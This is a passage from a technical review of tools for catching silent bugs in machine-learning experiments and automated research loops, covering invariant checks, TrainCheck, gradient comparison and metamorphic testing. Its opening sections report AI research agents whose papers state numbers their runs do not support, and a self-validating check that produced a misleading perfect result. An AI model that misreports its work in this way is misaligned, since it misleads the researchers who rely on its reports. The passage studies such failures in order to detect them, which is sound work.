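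A simple program can also be stricter than a language model. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote one that searches the agent's result files for each reported number and compares the words around it in the paper with the labels in the file. It wrongly accepted 7 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while a language model given the same evidence accepted 19. But the program could confirm only about a quarter of all the results, and most of those it left unconfirmed were correct. It is therefore useful for deciding which numbers a person should check, but its failure to confirm a number is not enough reason to accuse the agent of making it up.

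Running a program is not enough to verify a result. The program behind the 41-of-41 report ran correctly, but it took its list from the code it was supposed to check. In the audits Maier describes, agents recalculated headline results from saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. This confirms the last stage of the calculation but cannot expose a bug that had already corrupted the files. The journal editor found such faults by reading the code that produced the outputs.

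Newer models also do better, at least at describing their own work. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while the other six agents passed none. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its lead needs independent support, which the number-matching program partly provides. The program confirmed 76 per cent of the results in the GPT-6 Astra papers it checked and 63 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, against 8 to 17 per cent for the others. The two measures differ on Opus 5.5, which did better than those six agents with the judge but had only 14 per cent of its results confirmed.

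The failure rates from older models, such as GPT-4o-mini in Rawat and Flek's study and the 2025 models in Trehan and Chopra's, are therefore poor estimates for current ones. But the improvement in *Into the Unknown* is in how faithfully a paper reports its run. No study here shows a similar improvement in finding bugs that leave the paper and the records in agreement. Extra time does not seem to help either, since Lee and colleagues found that an agent's longer runs were no more likely to satisfy the conditions than its shorter ones.

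Outside readers often lack the material for the most effective checks. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 research systems and found that the code was public for 83 per cent of them, but the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run were public for only 38 per cent. With only the code, a reader can look for a bug but may not be able to tell whether that code produced the published number.

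## Invariant checks on models and training runs

An invariant is a property that must hold in any correct experiment, whatever score it produces. For example, every layer that is supposed to learn should change during training, and the prediction for one image should not depend on the other images processed with it. Some tools use invariants that programmers wrote by hand, while others derive them from training programs that already work.

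### Checks that need only a model and one batch

*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) presents a PyTorch library of 18 handwritten checks. A single call runs them all on a model and one batch, the group of examples that a network processes together. The median run takes one second. Each check returns a pass, a warning or a failure. A failure means there is almost certainly a bug, and a warning means something is odd but may be intentional.

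One check measures the loss before any training. An untrained classifier should give every class about the same probability, so its log loss should be close to ln C for C classes, or 2.303 for 10. A much higher value means that the model already often assigns high probability to the wrong class, for example because the random weights in its last layer are too large. The checking library only warns about a high value, since some well-known models start with one by default. With 10 classes, EfficientNet and MNASNet, two image models in torchvision, start at two to six times ln C.

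When a model starts from trained weights, its first loss should match the original model's rather than ln C. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Amazon, where the team checks language-model training before long runs. A training framework loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with some weight matrices transposed. The matrices were square, so their shapes were still correct. Training started at a loss of 17.08, compared with 1.48 for a correctly loaded copy and about 12.2 for guessing evenly among 200,000 possible tokens. The loss then fell as usual, and the run passed Amazon's checks for stable training, which did not test the loss value itself.

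The optimizer-coverage check compares the model's trainable parameters with the list that the optimizer holds. A common mistake is to create the optimizer and then replace the model's last layer to suit a new set of classes:

```python
optimizer = torch.optim.Adam(model.parameters())
model.fc = torch.nn.Linear(512, 10)   # this layer is not in the optimizer
```

The new layer keeps its random weights throughout training. The loss usually falls anyway, because the earlier layers adjust to the random one.

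A parameter on the optimizer's list still won't learn if no gradient reaches it. In PyTorch, `.detach()` passes a value forward but blocks gradients from flowing back, so one misplaced call can stop every earlier layer from learning. The gradient-flow check computes gradients once and fails if a trainable parameter has none. A gradient of exactly zero produces only a warning, because some designs deliberately start certain layers at zero.

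To compute gradients, the check needs a single number to differentiate. If the user supplies no loss, the library multiplies the outputs by random weights and adds them up. With an unweighted sum, every parameter of a classifier that outputs probabilities would look disconnected, because the probabilities always add up to 1.

The input-dependency check measures how the output responds to each input feature and reports features that have no effect in any example. Text reaches a language model as whole numbers, which have no gradient, so for text the check swaps inputs between examples and looks for any change in the output. This can expose a model that ignores its attention mask, which marks the padding added to make all the texts in a batch equally long, and so lets the padding affect its predictions. Gwardys found three models with this fault, YOSO, MRA and CPM-Ant, in Hugging Face's Transformers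 library.

To test batch independence, the library replaces the first example in the batch with a copy of the second and runs the model again. The outputs for the other examples should stay the same. They change if, for instance, the code normalizes probabilities across the examples in a batch instead of across the classes.

This check found a bug in GCViT, an image model in the widely used timm library. GCViT divides each image into windows and combines every window with a "global query" computed from the whole image. Suppose a batch holds images A and B, with two windows each. The windows are in the order A, A, B, B, so the code must copy the queries in the same order. It used `repeat`, which gives A, B, A, B, so the second window of A received the query from B. `repeat_interleave` gives the right order.

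Gwardys ran each image alone and then in a batch of four. The model's raw outputs, which averaged 0.21 in magnitude, changed by up to 0.01. After the fix, they changed by at most 0.0000003. Loss and accuracy curves can't reveal this bug, but it could still affect a search because the same model can get a different score when the evaluation batch size changes.

The last of these checks trains the model repeatedly on one batch. A working network should be able to memorize a few dozen examples, so the library warns if the loss does not drop to a tenth of its starting value. It reports a failure if the loss becomes infinite or NaN, or if it does not fall at all, as happens when the learning rate is zero.

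The library also inspects the gradients at every step of this test, which exposed a less obvious bug in one of 20 faulty programs that Gwardys wrote. The program added random noise and learned the strength of that noise during training. After a few updates the strength became undefined, but another line of code kept the undefined value out of the output, so training continued with a normal loss and without the noise.

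### Detection of planted bugs

Gwardys measured how many bugs the checks catch by planting 17 kinds of bug, a method called mutation testing. The bugs included a cut gradient path, an ignored attention mask and a last layer left out of the optimizer.

Gwardys first tuned the library on 103 models. An early version had passed its own tests but reported failures on 21 of these models before anyone had planted a bug. Gwardys then froze the code and tried it on 191 models from families not used in the tuning. The results for these models cover 2,561 planted bugs of 15 of the 17 kinds. A method got credit for a bug only if it failed the altered model and passed the original.

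| Method | What it tests | Planted bugs detected | Original models that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchtest2 | 18 checks on one batch | 78% | 6% |
| Training monitor | 100 training steps, for symptoms such as exploding gradients | 48% | 13% |
| Original torchtest (2019) | Every parameter changes in one step, and outputs are finite | 40% | 24% |
| Overfitting one batch | Loss falls by at least 10% in 100 steps | 22% | 0% |
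| Smoke test | One training step runs and gives a finite loss | 0% | 0% |

The 6 per cent is 11 models, and the checks were right to fail some of them. Gwardys examined the 14 models that failed with at least one of three random seeds. Eight of the findings were true, though not all were bugs, since one model ignores the attention mask by design. Five were false alarms, and one came from the reduced size of the test model. Counting warnings as well as failures raises detection to 90 per cent, but it also flags 23 per cent of the original models.

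The comparison favours torchtest2 because Gwardys wrote both the library and the planted bugs, and every kind of bug had at least one check designed to catch it. Gwardys also rewrote the training monitor from published descriptions, with new thresholds, because the existing monitors work only with Keras. The 78 per cent is therefore an estimate of how reliably the checks catch the bugs they target, on models Gwardys had not used for tuning, and not of the share of all silent bugs they would catch.

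### What overfitting one batch misses

Many practitioners rely on the one-batch test alone. Andrej Karpathy recommended it in 2018 and again in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019). *dropout overfit sanity check* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, suggests having coding agents run it too, before they spend a day on a full run. The test caught some of Gwardys's planted bugs almost every time and others almost never. The table shows the percentage of the unseen models on which each method detected the bug.

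| Planted bug | torchtest2 | Training monitor | Overfitting one batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined gradients | 94 | 87 | 100 |
| Learning rate of zero | 94 | 87 | 96 |
| Last layer missing from the optimizer | 94 | 87 | 2 |
| Gradient path cut inside the network | 94 | 87 | 1 |
| Half the input features ignored | 98 | 9 | 0 |
| Attention mask ignored | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Examples mixed within the batch | 61 | 2 | 0 |
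| Dropout active during evaluation | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The test can detect a bug only if the bug stops the loss from falling, and most of these don't. Memorizing a few dozen examples uses only a small part of a network's capacity. When the last layer is stuck at random values, the earlier layers can compensate, and when half the input is missing, the other half is usually enough to tell the examples apart. The bug in the last row involves dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and should stop during evaluation. The one-batch test misses it because the test never reaches evaluation. torchtest2 gave a warning for 70 per cent of the models with this bug, but the table doesn't count warnings.

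Some bugs even make the batch easier to memorize. Karpathy's essay mentions an off-by-one error that gives a model the value it is supposed to predict. Such a model would easily pass the one-batch test. The test also misses inputs paired with the wrong labels, because a network can memorize wrong labels as well as right ones. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022) point out this mislabeling risk in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*.

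However, Gwardys tested a lenient version that passed any model whose loss fell by 10 per cent, whereas Ben Braiek and Khomh require 100 per cent accuracy on the batch. The script that resized images to 1,024 pixels, one of the silent errors behind TrainCheck, also mistakenly froze the new last layer along with nearly everything else, so only the normalization layers could learn. The lenient test passed a reconstruction of this bug, but torchtest2 gave a warning because the loss did not drop to a tenth of its starting value. A stricter test would probably have caught more than 22 per cent of the planted bugs, though it would still have missed those that don't interfere with memorizing.

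Advice also differs on whether to switch off dropout and other forms of regularization, which make memorizing harder, during the test. *TFCheck* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2019) recommends switching them off and checking that the loss reaches zero. The 2026 blog post warns against switching off dropout by reflex. Ben Braiek and Khomh's 2022 paper gives a reason to leave regularization on for at least one run. The loss should then stay slightly above zero, so a smooth fall to almost zero suggests the regularization isn't working.

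### Learning invariants from programs that work

The library's checks run before the real training begins, so they can't detect a fault that appears later. Ben Braiek and Khomh built two early tools to automate checks during training, TFCheck and its successor TheDeepChecker, both for TensorFlow. For example, TFCheck compares the size of each layer's updates with the size of its weights and warns if the ratio is not between 0.0001 and 0.1. TFCheck raised at least one relevant warning on each of 15 faulty programs, but the trial included no correct programs, so it didn't measure how often the tool raises false alarms.

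TheDeepChecker can also detect a data loader that shuffles inputs and labels separately. Each pass through the data then pairs the inputs with new, wrong labels, so the loss on the first batch doesn't improve from one pass to the next.

Rules like these need thresholds, and someone has to think of each rule. TrainCheck, which Jiang, Zhou and colleagues built alongside their study of 88 silent errors, learns its rules from existing programs. In *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, a talk about the tool, Jiang and Huang (2026) give two examples of its yes-or-no checks, which test whether the copies of a weight on different GPUs agree and whether an optimizer step updates the parameters.

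TrainCheck first runs a trusted program, such as an official tutorial. It wraps the library's functions to record the arguments and result of every call, and it also records changes to the model and the optimizer. Each record includes context such as the training step and the GPU. Training a small language model on two GPUs produced about 92,000 records per step. To save space, the tool stores a hash of each array, which is a short code computed from the array's numbers. Hashes are enough to tell whether two arrays are equal.

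The tool then tries to fill in five templates with items from the records:

- two variables always have the same value;
- one event always happens during another, as a change in the weights happens during an optimizer step;
- certain functions always run together and in a fixed order;
- a function's arguments always agree, or always differ, between calls;
- a function's output always has certain attributes.

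If at least one case in the records fits a template, TrainCheck generates a rule and sorts the relevant cases into those that satisfy it and those that break it. The rule that would have caught the BLOOM bug, in which copies of the same weights diverged, starts as the claim that weights are always equal. Different weights normally have different values, so in Jiang, Zhou and colleagues' records, 38 cases broke this rule for every one that satisfied it. A method that kept only rules with few exceptions would have discarded this one.

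TrainCheck instead looks for a precondition, a condition that holds in every case that obeys the rule and in no case that breaks it. It starts by listing what the obeying cases have in common. In a simplified version of the BLOOM example, neither of the two weights was marked as split between GPUs, both were stored on a GPU, and they came from different members of a group of GPUs. The tool then removes any condition that the rule-breaking cases also meet, such as being stored on a GPU. The resulting rule is that two weights must be equal if they come from different members of the group and neither is marked as split.

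When a rule holds in several distinct situations, TrainCheck divides the cases that obey it into groups and looks for a precondition in each group. If it can't find one that works, it drops the rule.

In a new training run, the tool records only the data it needs to check the chosen rules. It reports a violation when a rule's precondition is true but the rule is broken, and includes the relevant records to help with debugging. The rules can come from a much smaller run. For example, a run on two GPUs was enough to learn the BLOOM rule.

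### How well TrainCheck works

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced 20 real errors, 6 of them from their earlier collection, and tested TrainCheck on them using rules learned from official example programs. TrainCheck detected 18, all within one training step of the fault taking effect. In the BLOOM case, gradient clipping first took effect in the second step and TrainCheck reported the problem in the third. Several standard monitors of loss, accuracy and gradient size together detected 2 of the 20 errors, both in models that had stopped learning altogether.

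TrainCheck missed two faults. One program miscalculated the number of steps and stopped training early, and a function damaged the saved copy of a model. Neither fault broke a rule TrainCheck could check, because the tool doesn't track ordinary counters or temporary variables.

The team also applied the rules to open bug reports on GitHub and found the causes of six problems. Users had already reported the symptoms, so only the causes were new, although Jiang, Zhou and colleagues describe the six as previously unknown silent errors. Three were also not silent in the sense used here, since one raised an error and two left training stuck. Developers have confirmed the bugs and fixed three of the six.

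In one of the silent cases, a user created the optimizer before wrapping the model for training on several GPUs. The wrapper built a new set of parameters, so the optimizer kept working on the old ones and the model did not learn. An optimizer-coverage check looks for this kind of mismatch. TrainCheck reported 100 violations, of which 52 pointed to the bug. Most of the others reflected details of the example program, such as its dropout rate.

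The published false-alarm rate is much lower. The team tested the rules on programs from a set of 63 without known bugs. Fewer than 2 per cent of results were false alarms when the rules came from five or six similar programs, and fewer than 5 per cent when they came from two or three. These figures apparently count rules, not runs. Six example programs can produce about 3,000 rules, so even a 2 per cent rate could mean 60 false alarms in one run. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reduced the set to the 100 rules they considered most important, which is manageable for a person. A research loop that stopped at every violation would still discard some good trials.

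With 100 randomly chosen rules, training typically took less than 2 per cent longer. A very small network slowed down the most, taking 1.6 times as long, because each training step was so short that recording made up much of the total time. Research loops that run many small experiments may therefore slow down more than is typical.

### Bugs outside the model and gaps in the reference

torchtest2 cannot detect most known silent bugs. Gwardys reviewed 28 PyTorch bugs that other researchers had reproduced from Stack Overflow, and only 3 were of a kind the library could detect. That count understates the library's value, because 13 of the 28 raise an error anyway and 6 are questions, not bugs. Of the nine remaining silent bugs, six are outside the model. For example, one program never reset its running loss, and another calculated accuracy from arrays of mismatched shapes.

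The second collection, TrainCheck's public set of 18 errors, gave a similar result. The library could in principle catch 3 of them, and most of the others were in the training loop, the data pipeline, the compiler, multi-GPU code or hardware. Gwardys reconstructed five of the catchable bugs from the two collections, and the library flagged all five. No check on a model could have caught the log-loss bug, because the fault was in the code that scored the predictions.

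TrainCheck covers more of the pipeline but needs a correct program to learn from. In tests by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, it detected 91 per cent of the errors it was capable of finding when it learned from two earlier runs of the same pipeline with different settings, 82 per cent when it learned from two similar pipelines, and 76 per cent when it learned from five randomly chosen tutorials. The errors it missed often involved specialized features. For example, one DeepSpeed bug affected mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only some of their sub-networks, and only 1 of the 15 available DeepSpeed tutorials trained such a model. TrainCheck also interferes with `torch.compile`, so it can't check compiled code, where some of the hardest bugs occur.

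A reference run can also share the bug. Wen and colleagues argue that this is likely when a training framework first supports a new model, because every run then uses the same new code. Their own system, Plumbline, compares the framework with the files and code that the model's developers released. It runs one training step in both and calculates the relative difference between their gradients for each part of the model:

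s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

Here g is the framework's gradient and g_ref is the gradient from the developers' code. The check fails if s is more than four times the difference that ordinary rounding and run-to-run variation would cause. The margin is narrow because runs with no known defect reached 3.44 times that difference.

In September and October 2026, the system found 61 problems in three frameworks and five models, 32 of them silent. Comparisons with an independent reference first revealed 29 of the silent problems, and at least 16 were in runs that had passed the checks for stable training. In one, some weights received eight times their correct gradient when the model was split across eight GPUs. In another, a low-precision optimizer rounded away most of its updates, so 92 per cent of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step did not. A check that every layer changes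 would probably have missed this, since some weights in each layer may still have changed.

Plumbline needs a second implementation of a model to check the model's gradients. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had none in the software versions that Wen and colleagues tested, so the gradient check gave no result for its layers. A layer that a research agent has just invented would have the same problem.

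## Metamorphic tests of data, model and scoring code

A newly invented layer has no second implementation to compare it with, but a tester can still compare its outputs on related inputs. For example, a program that averages a column of numbers must give the same answer after someone reorders the rows, and a tester can check this without knowing the correct average.

The general method is metamorphic testing. Let f be a program, x an input and T a change to that input. A metamorphic relation is a rule that must hold between f(x) and f(T(x)) if f is correct. The rule may say that the two outputs are equal, that one is twice the other, or that one is worse. If the outputs break the rule, the program has a bug, but the test doesn't show which output is wrong. A program can also satisfy the rule and still be incorrect. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*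 (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, defines a metamorphic relation more generally, as a rule that links two or more runs.

*Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing* (Xie, Ho and colleagues, 2010) uses the standard deviation as a simple example. Reordering the numbers or multiplying them by −1 must leave it unchanged, and multiplying them by 2 must double it.

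The choice of relations determines which bugs the tests catch. Suppose a program should divide by n when it computes the standard deviation, but divides by n − 1. For the numbers 2 and 4, the correct answer is 1 and the program returns 1.41. It passes all three tests, because its wrong answer also doubles when the numbers do. A test that writes every number twice would catch the bug, because the standard deviation should stay the same but the program's answer falls from 1.41 to 1.15.

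In a machine-learning pipeline, f can be the data loader, the scorer, a trained model, or the whole procedure that takes a dataset, trains a model and returns predictions.

### From test cases to learning programs

Tsong Yueh Chen proposed metamorphic testing in 1998 as a way to make new test cases from old ones. *Properties of Machine Learning Applications for Use in Metamorphic Testing* (Murphy, Kaiser and colleagues, 2008) applied it to machine learning programs and classified the changes a tester can make. *Automatic Detection of Metamorphic Properties of Software* (Hasan, 2009) lists six: reordering the data, reversing it, adding a constant, multiplying by a constant, removing data and adding data. Hasan's project tried to detect automatically which of these properties a function has.

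Xie and colleagues then found faults in Weka, a popular machine-learning package. One was in its naive Bayes classifier, which estimates how common each feature value is within each class. Adding the same constant to a feature in every example should not change the predictions, but in Weka it sometimes did.

This happened because Weka rounded each value to a multiple of the average gap between distinct training values. If the training values are 2, 5, 7, 7 and 10, the gap is 2.67, and a new value of 6.5 rounds to 5.33, as the training value 5 does. Adding 1 to every value turns 6.5 into 7.5, which rounds to 8, as do the former 7s. The new example now resembles different training examples, even though the distances between the unrounded values have not changed.

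### Relations for each stage of a pipeline

The table lists relations that suit a research loop. Each change applies to training and test data alike unless the table says otherwise.

| Stage | Change | What must hold | A bug it can expose | Where it does not apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading | Reorder the rows of the feature file | Same predictions | Code matches labels to rows by position, not by ID | Time series; only approximate for neural networks |
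| Preprocessing | Rescale a feature, such as metres to feet | Same predictions | Code normalizes one split but not the other | Methods that compare raw distances or penalize large weights |
| Preprocessing | Alter the test rows only | Identical trained model | Code calculates averages or encodings before the split | Methods that use unlabelled test inputs on purpose |
| Training | Reorder the features | Same predictions | Code reads the label from the wrong column | Images and text, where position matters |
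| Training | Rename the classes | Same predictions under the new names | Code works only for labels 0 and 1 | Tied classes; classes with a natural order |
| Training | Change a setting under search, with a fixed seed | Different trained weights | The setting never reaches the optimizer | Settings that the chosen model does not use |
| Inference | Change the batch size | Same predictions, apart from rounding | Examples affect one another | Models that normalize across the batch by design |
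| Scoring | Reorder predictions and labels together | Same score | A small last batch counts too much | Measures that depend on row order |
| Scoring | Shuffle the predictions but not the labels | Worse score for a good model | The scorer ignores the predictions | Models that predict nearly the same for every row |

These tests would have caught several bugs from earlier sections. Renaming the classes from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 changed the probabilities returned by scikit-learn's faulty calibration routine. Changing the learning rate would have had no effect under the DeepSpeed bug that replaced it with a default. The batch-size test uses the same idea as torchtest2's check for batch independence.

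Reordering the examples can catch the Keras averaging bug, which turned losses of 10, 10 and 9 into a reported mean of 9.5. If the same losses arrive in the order 10, 9, 10, the batch means are 9.5 and 10, and the reported mean becomes 9.75. Order shouldn't affect the mean, so a tester can tell that at least one of the results is wrong without knowing the true value.

Most of these rules require something to stay the same, and a program that ignores its input satisfies all of those. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* therefore pairs "must-hold" relations with "must-change" ones. The useful must-change relation for a scorer is in the last row of the table. Shuffling a good model's predictions should change the score, because it attaches them to the wrong examples.

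Three chatbot comparisons end in a win for A, a win for B and a tie. A model gives probability 0.8 to the correct outcome each time and 0.1 to each of the others, so its log loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. If every prediction is moved down one row and the last one is moved to the top, each row gives only 0.1 to the actual outcome, and the loss rises to −ln 0.1, or 2.30. The faulty scorer that Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe would fail this test because it would return 0.0 both times. It would also fail if the bug had produced a constant 0.94, a score nobody would have found suspicious.

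The test is less reliable on small or lopsided data. With only a few rows, a random shuffle may leave most predictions in place, so it is safer to shift them as above or shuffle several times. If 99 per cent of the rows have the same label, shuffling can reduce accuracy only slightly, even when the scorer is correct.

### Experiments with planted bugs

Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*, planted bugs with a tool that changes one line of a program at a time. They discarded changes that crashed the program or didn't affect its output. Their metamorphic relations caught 20 of the remaining 28 bugs, or 71 per cent, but the rate differed greatly between the two programs they tested.

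One program recognized handwritten digits with a support vector machine, a classifier that compares examples only through a function called a kernel. The simplest kernel multiplies two images pixel by pixel and adds up the products. The order of addition doesn't affect the sum, so reordering the pixels in the same way in every image cannot change the result, and the team could require the results from before and after the reordering to agree to within 0.000001.

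This relation caught all 12 bugs in the program, but the team had counted six different bugs twice, once for each of two kernels. All six made the program read the label from the wrong column. After the reordering, that column held a different pixel, so the program learned to predict something else. Counting each bug once lowers the overall detection rate to 14 of 22, or 64 per cent. Reordering the training rows caught none of the six.

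The other program was a ResNet, a neural network that sorted small colour photographs into ten classes. It relies on which pixels are next to each other, so the team could not reorder pixels freely. Instead, they swapped the red, green and blue channels, or rotated and mirrored every image. A network can do equally well on the changed images if its weights change to match, but training might not find those weights.

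They also multiplied the test images by a positive constant k. The program normalizes each image by subtracting its mean μ and dividing by its standard deviation σ, and

(kx − kμ) / (kσ) = (x − μ) / σ

so a trained network must give the same output as before. Together, the relations caught 8 of the 16 ResNet bugs. One of these had a minus sign in place of a plus in the loss function. Each training run took about ten hours, even on a tenth of the data, and the experiments added up to 163 days of computing. Multiplying by a constant required no retraining and still caught two of the eight.

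The same group next tested a program already in use for predicting computer outages (Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues, 2019, *Metamorphic Testing of a Deep Learning based Forecaster*). They wrote 19 relations, 10 for the part that measures correlations and 9 for the neural network that makes the forecasts. The relations exposed eight previously unknown issues, although the program had passed the usual validation. Some of the eight may be design weaknesses more than bugs. Six relations failed, and only one of them must hold mathematically (a column's correlation with an exact copy of itself is 1). Others tested for desirable behaviour, such as ignoring outliers.

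The team did not have the program's source code, so they planted 44 bugs in a forecaster of their own and caught 29. One useful pair of relations tested the scaling step, which converts each value x to (x − min)/(max − min) using the minimum and maximum of the training data. Adding 309 to all the data leaves the converted values unchanged, so the forecast must rise by about 309. Adding a large constant to the validation data alone should change the forecast in some other way. If the forecast rises by exactly that constant, the program is taking its minimum and maximum from the validation data, which is a leak.

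| Program | Study | Planted bugs | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Xie and colleagues | 24 | 19 |
| Naive Bayes | Xie and colleagues | 26 | 20 |
| Support vector machine | Dwarakanath and colleagues, 2018 | 12 (six bugs, two kernels) | 12 |
| ResNet | Dwarakanath and colleagues, 2018 | 16 | 8 |
| Forecasting network | Dwarakanath and colleagues, 2019 | 44 | 29 |

These rates apply to small, mechanical changes to one line. Silent bugs in real projects often come from misunderstanding a library function, and none of the three studies deliberately planted bugs of this kind.

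Xie and colleagues also checked whether ordinary scores would have revealed their planted bugs. On easy simulated data, the correct naive Bayes program misclassified 0.07 per cent of examples in cross-validation, and so did five of the faulty versions. The nearest neighbours method labels a new example by a vote among the k most similar training examples. In one faulty version, a missing plus sign made similarity depend on the last feature alone, but the error was only 1.55 per cent, so a search would have treated it as a good model.

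Reordering the features exposed the missing plus sign, but only on 7.67 per cent of the randomly generated datasets. A test on a single dataset would miss it 92 per cent of the time, and a test on 30 datasets about 9 per cent of the time. Simple classifiers run quickly on small random datasets, so there is little reason to test only one.

### Setting a tolerance when training is random

Training a network twice on the same data usually gives two different models. The program draws random starting weights and shuffles the examples, and a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order. A relation between two training runs therefore needs a tolerance.

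Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the program's random draws, made the ResNet repeatable on an ordinary processor but not on a GPU, so Dwarakanath and colleagues avoided GPUs in the 2018 study. A fixed seed also doesn't make the two runs in a metamorphic relation equivalent. If the test swaps the red and blue channels but not the corresponding starting weights, training starts from a different position relative to the data.

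For the correct ResNet, the standard deviation of the test loss across colour orders was at most 4.8. The team counted a bug as caught if the standard deviation exceeded 9. Any limit between 5 and 9 would have given the same result, but a limit of 10 would have missed two of the eight bugs.

In their 2019 study, Dwarakanath and colleagues based the tolerance on repeated runs. Ten runs of the unchanged forecaster gave forecasts with a mean of 72.5 and a standard deviation of 14.7. The standard error is 14.7/√10, or 4.64, so the range within 1.96 standard errors of the mean is 63.4 to 81.6. They propose treating any result outside this range as a bug, with 95 per cent confidence.

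That rule is too strict, because the range describes the uncertainty of the average, not the spread of single runs. Two of the ten unchanged runs, at 33.3 and 83.2, fall outside it. If the tester adds 309 to all the data and the new forecast is 371, subtracting 309 leaves 62. That counts as a bug under the rule, although the unchanged program often varies by more than that.

For one new run, the appropriate range is a prediction interval, the mean plus or minus t·s·√(1 + 1/n). Here n is 10, s is 14.7, and t, which allows for the small number of runs, is 2.26. The range is then 37.7 to 107.3, so 62 passes easily. But so would the result of many a serious bug. Comparing the averages of two groups of runs narrows the tolerance:

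| Comparison | Largest difference that passes |
|---|---|
| One new run, by the published rule | 9 |
| One new run, by a prediction interval | 35 |
| Average of 10 changed runs with 10 unchanged | 14 |
| Average of 30 changed runs with 30 unchanged | 8 |

The last three figures assume roughly normal variation, which the outlying 33.3 makes doubtful. Even if that assumption holds, detecting a 5-unit shift 80% of the time would take about 135 runs of each kind.

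The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of relations tested. If a tester applied 19 independent statistical relations to a correct program, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, at least one would fail 62 per cent of the time. To keep the overall rate at 5 per cent, a loop that stops at any failure would need to cut the rate for each relation to about 0.26 per cent, which would require even more runs.

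Relations that don't require retraining take less compute to test. The scorer, the data loader and a trained model in evaluation mode normally give repeatable results, apart from rounding. For the GCViT bug, a tolerance of 0.00001 separates the faulty model from the corrected one by a wide margin, and a single pair of runs is enough.

### When a correct program breaks a relation

Some plausible relations are false for some algorithms. For example, deleting a class that a nearest-neighbour program did not predict can change its prediction. Suppose the seven closest training examples are three of class A, two of B and two of C, so the program predicts A. If class C is deleted from the training data, two other examples move into the closest seven. If both are of class B, a correct program then predicts B, by four to three.

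Rescaling a single feature can have the same effect. Suppose one neighbour is 1 unit away along the first feature and another is 2 units away along the second. Multiplying the first feature by 3 changes the distances to 3 and 2, so the second neighbour becomes the closer one. Xie and colleagues' proof that rescaling is safe for nearest neighbours assumes that every feature is multiplied by the same number.

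A metamorphic relation may follow from the algorithm, in which case a violation can reveal a bug, or it may only be something a user would expect. A violated expectation can still be worth knowing about. Weka's nearest-neighbour program broke ties by choosing whichever class came first in the list, so renaming the classes could change a prediction. This isn't a mistake, because the program has to break ties somehow, but a user might not want a diagnosis to depend on the order of a list.

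The line between the two groups depends on the specification. Weka's naive Bayes added 1 to every class count, a standard way to avoid zero probabilities, so it gave some probability to classes with no training examples. Xie and colleagues count this as a defect, but someone who wanted that behaviour would say the relation was wrong.

### Relations written by language models

People have traditionally had to think of metamorphic relations themselves, which has limited the method's use. According to Zheng and colleagues, language models can now suggest relations from documentation and source code, write the code that changes the inputs, and run the tests in a loop. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) proposes adding such relations to existing fuzz drivers, the small programs that feed generated inputs to a library.

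General checks cover few types of silent bug in deep-learning libraries, so fuzzers also need checks written for particular bugs. Zhang and colleagues, whose fuzzer adapts old bug reports to similar functions, sorted silent library bugs into nine types. Only wrong gradients had a fully general check. Three more types had a partial one, which compares two ways of running the same code, such as on a CPU and a GPU, but misses a logic error if both share it. One old report described functions that should have changed a setting temporarily but changed it for the rest of the program. To find similar bugs, a fuzzer has to compare the setting before and after the call.

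The fuzzer used a language model to write a check for each case and then review the outcome to remove false alarms. Besides the 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, it found 48 crashes across PyTorch, TensorFlow and MindSpore. The silent bugs are better evidence that the written checks work, since a crash is noticeable without them.

Language models can also misjudge what a program is supposed to do. Metamon, a tool by Zheng and colleagues, uses a language model to compare a program's documentation with its recorded behaviour. On 9,482 pairs of documentation and tests, 72 per cent of the mismatches it reported were real, and it found 48 per cent of all mismatches. Changes to the input can also be wrong. The survey cites a study of bug-detection tools in which many publicly shared code changes meant to preserve a program's behaviour altered it.

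A research agent that writes its own relations may repeat a misunderstanding from its code, but this is less likely if it derives the relations from the definition of the score. The agent in the log-loss case assumed that its labels were numbers. Even with that assumption, it could have written the shuffling test from the definition of log loss and seen the test fail.

### Bugs that pass every relation

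A metamorphic test misses a bug that affects both runs in the same way. The relations for the ResNet missed all four bugs in the network's architecture, including one that added extra channels in the wrong place. The altered network still works as an image classifier, and it learns about equally well whatever order the colours are in. Zheng and colleagues note that tests of language models have a similar limit, because a model will look consistent if it repeats the same false claim however the tester phrases the question.

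Testing more relations catches more bugs, but can still miss some. A scorer that always divides by 940 on a test set of 1,000 rows passes both scoring tests in the table, but duplicating every row would double its reported accuracy and expose the bug. A scorer that divides by 94 per cent of the number of rows it receives would pass that test too. To catch this bug, the tester needs an input with a known score. Predictions copied from the labels must score exactly 100 per cent, and this scorer would report about 106.

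## Whole experiments with a known answer

An automated research loop can reach a wrong conclusion even when every part of its pipeline passes its own tests, because the fault can lie in how the parts fit together or in how the loop picks and describes a winner. A researcher can test for such faults by running the loop, from raw data to written report, on an experiment whose answer is already known. The experiment can be a negative control, which should find nothing, or a positive control, which should find an effect the researcher planted. It can also compare two identical methods or reproduce a published result.

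### Shuffled labels

The simplest negative control is to randomly shuffle the labels of a real dataset. The features then carry no information about the labels, so a model should do no better than guessing on held-out data.

With two equally common classes, guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. Over n test cases, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

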